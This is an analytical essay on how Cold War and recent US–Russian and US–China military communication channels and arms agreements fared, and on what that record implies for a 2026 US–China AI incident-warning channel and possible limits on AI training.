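In late 2021 the United States suspended its high-level military dialogue with Russia. According to The Washington Times (2026), this channel let senior commanders quickly warn each other about movements and clear up misunderstandings. It cost almost nothing. Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026) confirms that the United States suspended it shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore it after talks in Abu Dhabi.

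Washington cut off the dialogue at a particularly bad time, when Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border and the risk of a mistaken move by either side was rising. The channel then stayed closed for more than four years, although governments that valued it highly should have restored it quickly. The simplest explanation is the sceptics' view that the dialogue was marginal, so Washington could end it in protest without losing anything it needed.

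The defenders can reply that the two militaries kept communicating. In *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again*, Ryan (2026), a retired American officer who took part in many such exchanges, writes that the lines of communication "never completely closed" and that senior officers occasionally telephoned each other. In November 2024, for example, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, called the American General CQ Brown. Gerasimov wanted to warn him that Russian ships would be firing missiles in the eastern Mediterranean, near American warships, according to ABC News' *Russia's top military officer gave his US counterpart advance notice*.

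Within weeks of the invasion, Washington and Moscow also set up a new line between US European Command and Russia's defence management centre to keep their forces from clashing by accident. Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* reports that a Russian speaker in Wiesbaden tested it twice a day, but that by late November 2022 the Americans had used it only once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. They did not use it on 15 November, when a missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. The missile was probably Ukrainian, but for some hours nobody could be sure, and officials had earlier imagined using the line if a Russian missile crossed NATO airspace.

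A similar line in Syria, where American and Russian forces operated close together from 2015, was much busier. In September 2016 the Russians used it to stop American aircraft that were bombing Syrian soldiers by mistake. It failed to prevent a clash in February 2018, when Syrian forces and Russian mercenaries attacked an American position. Russian officers denied any part in the attack, and American counterstrikes reportedly killed between 200 and 300 of the attackers. Such a line can prevent a clash only if the people at each end know what their own side is doing and will admit it.

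The European Leadership Network thinks the Syrian line lasted partly because the Pentagon insisted from the start that it was not cooperation. That may help explain why the high-level dialogue was treated differently. A government that suspends a friendly-sounding dialogue shows the public that relations have broken down, so P, the political value of suspending it, is high. A government gains little by cutting a phone line for avoiding collisions, because the line does not suggest friendship.

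### China's suspension in 2022

In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended several military exchanges with the United States, including yearly talks on safety at sea that resemble the INCSEA review. The US defence secretary and top general could not reach their Chinese counterparts during the crisis. According to The Washington Times (2024), the working group on safety at sea met in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021. The talks are running again, and China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports a meeting in Shanghai that November.

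The Chinese government has an unusual reason to cut such talks. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, argue that Beijing thinks crisis channels make American forces bolder, because a navy that expects to settle any accident by telephone will sail closer to China's coast. If that is right, Beijing could see B, the safety benefit of keeping the talks, as close to zero or even negative, and their low cost would not be enough reason to keep them. American officers may still be right that the talks make accidents less likely.

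Winkler also suggests a bureaucratic reason. INCSEA is an agreement between governments, whereas the Chinese arrangements are only between defence ministries, so China's leaders may feel freer to overrule them.

### What the new cases do to each explanation

The table separates legal force from use, because several measures did much better on one than on the other.

| US–Russian measure | Cost | In legal force | In use |
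|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | High | Ended 2019 | No |
| Open Skies | Medium | Both countries left, 2020–21 | No |
| New START | High | Expired February 2026 | Limits observed until expiry; data and notices stopped in 2023 |
| Hotline | Low | Apparently | Disputed; leaders did not use it in 2022–24 |
| INCSEA | Low | Apparently | Reviews in six of the eight years to 2021; unknown since |
| 1988 launch notices | Low | Yes, as of March 2026 | Yes, as of March 2026 |
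| High-level military dialogue | Low | No treaty | Suspended 2021–26 |

If we count Open Skies as costly, none of the three costly agreements survived and three of the four cheap measures did. This gap is wider than in the Cold War and favours the view that cheapness helps a measure last. But if the three survivors were picked at random from the seven, there would be about a one in nine chance that all three were cheap. If Open Skies counts as cheap, that chance rises to two in seven. New START's built-in expiry date weakens the comparison further.

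Being cheap clearly isn't enough for a channel to survive a crisis, since the United States cut one cheap channel and China cut several. These suspensions make more sense if the channels were marginal, but sceptics then have to explain why Moscow kept sending launch notices in 2023 and why the US Navy kept meeting the Russians after Crimea. Defenders of the measures can explain the notices and meetings, but they have to say why Washington gave up a channel for avoiding misunderstandings just before a war.

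Who gets hurt when a measure stops could explain both sets of cases. A country that withholds a launch notice endangers itself immediately. A country that suspends a dialogue can expect the other side to miss it more, and can still telephone if something urgent comes up. Beijing seems to have reasoned this way in 2022, and Washington may have in 2021.

This explanation fits the cases partly because it was based on them, so it needs to be tested against a new crisis. It implies that in the next serious one, Washington or Moscow will probably suspend the restored military dialogue again, while the launch notices continue. If Russia stopped announcing its launches but continued the dialogue, the explanation would be wrong.

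## Using the Cold War record as a precedent for AI agreements

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Researchers had proposed such arrangements for years, often citing Cold War measures as evidence that rivals could make them work. Whether the Cold War record supports these researchers depends on which measures they count and what they are trying to prove.

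### Who cites the record

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made an early case for using the Cold War record as a precedent in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS think-tank paper on how military AI could lead to unintended wars. They cite the Open Skies Treaty and INCSEA as examples of rivals cooperating to avoid miscalculation. Their introduction does not mention that the United States had left Open Skies less than two months earlier. It does describe older failures from the decades around 1900, when governments wrote rules on poison gas and air-delivered weapons that often fit the eventual weapons poorly, and restraint frequently collapsed in wartime. But those rules limited how wars were fought, so they are poor evidence about how long a hotline would last.

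*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised. Participants suggested measures such as crisis hotlines, shared incident reports and joint exercises. The introduction lists historical examples, including direct lines for nuclear crises, rules for rival navies, and exchanges of troop data under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. The list does not distinguish measures that lasted from those that did not, although Russia had suspended that treaty in 2007. The paper acknowledges that governments can easily discard confidence-building measures.

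In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on the national security law site Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) takes the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement as models. Ruhl admits that hotlines are hard to assess, since most of the messages are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without hotlines. Ruhl also notes that China has ignored hotlines in crises, but names no Cold War measure that failed. Neither superpower clearly used the 1971 agreement in a crisis. Ruhl also lists Afghanistan among the crises that leaders used the hotline to try to de-escalate, although Carter's message was a protest.

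*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a plan by Godek and Elmgren from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a more recent precedent. It recommends a standing dialogue that adapts the format of the yearly American–Chinese talks on safety at sea. According to its summary, the two countries can sustain such dialogues if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in them. The summary omits that China suspended the talks on safety at sea in 2022.

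Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, makes a more limited claim about the Cold War precedent. She thinks the history can "shed some light" on the prospects for AI measures, but that today's geopolitics and the nature of the technology create new difficulties.

Opponents of AI agreements also choose their examples selectively, citing only failures instead of only measures that survived. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, but leave out the hotline, INCSEA and the treaties that both superpowers broadly kept.

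### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them.

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal.

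Xi visited Washington later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, covers the resulting announcement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House version calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version calls it AI.

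Little seems to have been settled since. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that the United States was still preparing to propose the system on 3 October. In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's own models. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

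Six days later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or how the recipient should respond to one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, gives a less specific Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US,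 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes an agreement on guardrails but not what they are. Neither Bessent's account nor Xi's mentions the incident channel. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In 1963 Washington and Moscow sent their first test message ten weeks after signing the hotline memorandum. The memorandum had an annex specifying the circuits and coded tapes, whereas the September announcement is only a promise to set something up. For now, the announcement is less like the hotline than like the Basic Principles of 1972, which gave officials nothing to use in a crisis.

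Lonergan observes that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them. They also include no verification or enforcement. She therefore evaluates them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. INCSEA banned some tactics that navies had been using, so sceptics had to argue that the bans were unimportant. Because the AI channel bans nothing, its marginality is in question from the start. It certainly requires little of either government. Its value depends on whether governments send warnings through it and whether those warnings change what the other side does.

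### A procedure for using the precedent

None of these proposals explains how to get from a Cold War case to a conclusion about AI. Three steps would make the argument easier to check:

1. **State the claim.** "The hotline worked" could mean that a channel can last, that governments will use it in a crisis, or that it will lead to deeper limits.
2. **Choose the comparison group to suit the claim, and include the failures.** A claim about use needs the unanswered calls as well as the answered ones.
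3. **Check the conditions.** If a measure worked because each side could see what the other was doing, it may not work where they cannot.

| Claim | Comparison group | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| A channel can last | Cheap US–Soviet and US–Russian measures; US–China channels | Most stay in force, but governments sometimes suspend meetings |
| Governments will use it in a crisis | Every crisis in which the two sides had a channel | Washington and Moscow often did; Beijing usually did not |
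| It leads to deeper limits | Small measures, whether or not limits followed | They led to similar measures more clearly than to limits |
| Rivals can agree on a demanding limit and keep it | Costly treaties and abandoned talks | Several lasted through crises, but many proposals failed |

### Working through an incident channel

The easiest claim to support is that an incident channel can last. Most cheap Cold War agreements stayed in legal force, and so did most of the cheap American–Russian measures after 2014. Washington and Beijing have also created many channels, including a presidential telephone link in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland find that China tends to suspend military contacts during a crisis and negotiate about communications afterwards. An AI channel would probably remain formally in place but could be unavailable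 during a crisis.

To judge whether the two governments would use it, we can look at the crises that Freeman and McFarland describe since the 1998 link.

| Year | Crisis | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision between an American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter | The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
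| 2016 | Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone | The Chinese ship acknowledged radio messages but ignored the request |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | The top American general reassured his counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | American defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | American shooting down of a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister refused a call |

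Communication worked promptly in one of six crises (17 per cent), while American and Soviet leaders apparently used the hotline in at least four of the five crises from 1967 to 1983. Someone who cites only the Soviet cases might therefore expect leaders to use an AI channel about 80 per cent of the time. The combined figure for both groups is five out of 11, or 45 per cent.

The gap is partly a matter of definition. The Soviet figure includes any message, even Carter's protest. If we count only crises in which we know a message reassured the other side, only 1967 remains, and the Soviet figure falls to one in five. The Chinese figure could also be too low, because Freeman and McFarland were explaining why calls fail, and some successful calls may still be secret.

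The exception in 2020 may be the most useful case. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because it thought an American attack might be imminent. In 2023 the Americans wanted to talk about a balloon they had already shot down, so China had less to learn from a call. China might therefore want to hear from the United States if an American AI model broke into a Chinese power company. But the United States would be demanding an explanation if a Chinese model broke into an American power company, and China might not answer its call.

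The version of the channel Bessent described could partly avoid this problem. Each government would report incidents involving its own models, so a warning, like a notice of a missile launch, would be useful even if the recipient did not reply.

### When a government would rather stay silent

A government has less reason to report an AI incident it caused than to give notice of a missile launch, because a rival will probably detect the launch anyway but may never detect the incident or trace it to its source.

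Let q be the chance that the rival would trace the incident without a warning. Let H be the harm to the responsible government if the rival mistakes the incident for an attack, and let A be the cost of admitting it. That cost could include embarrassment and revealing what a model can do. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rival treats any unannounced incident it traces as an attack, but always believes a warning. The government then does better by sending a warning when

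qH > A

If H is 100 and A is 20, the government should send a warning when q exceeds 20 per cent. For a missile launch, q is close to 100 per cent, so the government should clearly send one. For a model that briefly enters a foreign network, q could be much lower.

Distrust makes silence more attractive. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of disbelieving the warning and treating the incident as an attack, q must exceed 50 per cent before a warning is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why states might use a channel reliably for launch notices and hardly ever for AI warnings. The Soviet Union kept quiet about its 1983 false alarm despite the 1971 agreement.

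The responsible government may not know that an incident has happened. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

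A channel only for AI incidents would not have helped at that point, because officials who believed the report had no AI incident to announce. Asking Beijing about the ship might have helped, although Beijing's denial would not have settled the matter. This is a reason to let a channel carry questions about any dangerous situation, as the 1963 hotline did, and not only notices about AI models.

### Companies, clocks and chains of command

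The naval officers who met under INCSEA commanded the captains whose conduct they discussed, but AI companies are not part of a similar chain of command. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, makes this point about the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 and which she sees as a possible template. The centers send notices about the governments' own weapons and activities, so each government already has the information it needs. Private companies do most frontier AI research, and Washington only encourages them to submit models to the government.

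Al-Sayed notes that some recent hacking by AI models became known only because the companies reported it, and that some breaches became known months later. A channel that can transmit a warning in a minute is of little use if a company takes months to tell its government. In 1962 the main delay was in sending messages between capitals, but with AI it could be in getting the news from a laboratory to the official who has to send the warning.

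Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and researchers understand the models but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Godek and Elmgren would put industry representatives and technical officials in the dialogue's subgroups. This would help with interpreting an incident but would not oblige a company to disclose one.

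The two governments also differ in who speaks for them on AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains that China assigns the subject to its foreign ministry's arms control department, while Washington divides it among several agencies. Linguists and technicians staffed the Cold War hotline around the clock. An AI channel needs a comparable office whose staff know which officials to contact at any hour.

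They would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Under INCSEA, by contrast, a captain who complained could name the rule the other ship had broken.

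Speed is a harder problem. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, an expert whose proposals AsiaOne reports, imagines a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. In June 1967, getting an answer took about an hour even by hotline. CNAS warns that combat could become too fast for people to control, and no message between leaders could interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds.

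A channel could still help after the first exchange, while leaders are deciding whether to escalate. Jiang suggests using it to tell the other side that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is especially useful because a government could send it before knowing the cause. These messages help only if someone is waiting for them. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement is relevant because a rule that a person must approve major military action would give that person time to read a warning. Jiang also worries that both countries could use the same words about human control to justify very different levels of autonomy.

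Chinese doubts about hotlines add to the delay. According to Freeman and McFarland, lower-level officials in China risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to another government on their own, so they wait until the leadership has decided on a response. Chinese strategists also describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick explanation could waste those chances.

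These doubts may apply less to AI. Beijing objects to crisis channels partly because it thinks they legitimise American military operations near China, and a warning about a malfunctioning model would not do that. A text system could also help with the hierarchy. Freeman and McFarland endorse Ruhl's idea of letting an official acknowledge a message without formally replying, so the sender at least knows it has arrived.

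### Working through a limit on AI training

A limit on training might cap the computing power a developer uses to build one model. A precedent for such a limit would be a case in which rivals agreed to give up a capability they wanted and then kept their promise. The hotline and INCSEA are not such cases, because neither limited the two sides' forces.

The right comparison for a demanding AI agreement is with demanding arms agreements and the talks that failed. The history of SALT II and the ABM Treaty suggests that such an agreement would not necessarily collapse in the first crisis. But governments signed only the limits they especially valued, so we cannot tell from those treaties how likely governments are to sign one on AI.

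Coe and Vaynman's dilemma between too little monitoring and too much exposure may be worse for AI than it was for missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could examine the software and the records of what each chip had done, but they might learn valuable military or commercial secrets.

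Dodge and Hochberg consider verification nearly impossible. In a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. This is a strong objection to limits on how governments use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because a very large training run needs many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, whatever people later do with the model.

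Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also weakens the objection. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips, including chips available through cloud services and chips already sold abroad. To do this, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is part of what monitors of a training limit would need to know. They are right that smugglers and foreign cloud customers evade the present controls. Export controls can be useful even if they only slow a rival down, but a government that has stopped training larger models needs more assurance that its rival has stopped too.

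The two countries' unequal positions are another obstacle. A fixed cap would stop the leading country first and let the other catch up. Dodge and Hochberg think this is why China favours regulation, and Sedensky reports that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on similar grounds. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that Monday.

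Industry support is one respect in which conditions are more favourable for AI agreements than they were in the Cold War. Al-Sayed reports that Anthropic called for slowing AI progress in 2026 and that the heads of other AI companies endorsed the idea. Their support could make a limit easier to enforce in the United States, but it would not help the US government see what Chinese laboratories were doing.

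Ruhl's suggestion that governments announce major training runs falls between a channel and a limit. It resembles notices of missile launches, but a rival can see a launch and usually cannot see a training run, so an announcement could give the rival new information. In that respect it is closer to the New START data that Russia stopped supplying in 2023, and we should expect a government in a crisis to withhold it sooner than it would withhold launch notices.

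### Whether small measures lead to larger ones

Many supporters of an incident channel expect it to grow. Xiao would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and develop them into more formal crisis mechanisms. Shoker and colleagues also think confidence-building measures can start small and become formal rules, which is useful when governments distrust each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an emergency.

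Even a simple channel could plausibly make officials work on definitions, because they cannot report an incident until they have decided what counts as one. Godek and Elmgren list shared definitions as the first function of their dialogue and notification procedures as the third. Al-Sayed similarly thinks that agreeing on a standard message format could push governments to consider technical and organisational questions, and perhaps lead to wider rules.

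The Cold War record supports part of this argument. INCSEA's first annual review led to the 1973 protocol, and the 1971 duty to announce some missile launches grew into a broader one in 1988. In both cases, one modest measure led to another of the same kind.

The evidence that risk-reduction measures led to limits on weapons is much weaker. The superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum, but they had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I the day after INCSEA was signed, so INCSEA could hardly have caused them. Improving relations probably helped produce all three agreements. After 1972 the US Navy kept meeting the Soviets but refused even to give advance notice of exercises.

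Vice Admiral Larson opposed those notices partly because of the precedent they would set, which shows that the stepping-stone argument can backfire. An American official who opposes limits on AI could reject an incident channel for the same reason. Supporters who want Washington to adopt the channel quickly may do better to present it as useful in itself.

Critics have the opposite worry, that a small measure will take the place of a serious one. Al-Sayed calls the nuclear-centre model "pointless" for AI unless the companies are regulated. She thinks focusing on messages between governments can hide developers' safety failures. A government could also answer demands for regulation by pointing to its new channel with China, even if nobody had used it.

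The Limited Test Ban is probably a better Cold War example than the hotline of the risk that a limited measure will replace a more ambitious one. It stopped the tests whose fallout had alarmed the public, but underground testing continued and talks on a complete ban lapsed. The partial ban did a great deal of good, so people who wanted a complete ban could reasonably have supported it while regretting the loss of some public pressure to go further.

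Supporters of the incident channel can reply that it would not displace any serious alternative, since Washington currently rejects global AI regulation. This is a good reply for now, but it becomes weaker the more likely a real limit is later. Suppose a training limit would be worth 50 times as much as the channel. If creating the channel lowered the chance of getting the limit by two percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the channel's benefit. If it raised the chance by two points, the channel's total value would double. There are too few Cold War cases to determine even whether the channel would raise or lower that chance.

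We could learn more from whether Washington makes company reporting mandatory. An incident channel needs prompt information from AI developers, so a government that intends to use it has a strong reason to require that information. A reporting rule that resulted from the channel would change what companies do and strengthen the stepping-stone argument. If Washington opens the channel but leaves reporting voluntary, critics will have better grounds for calling the channel a substitute.
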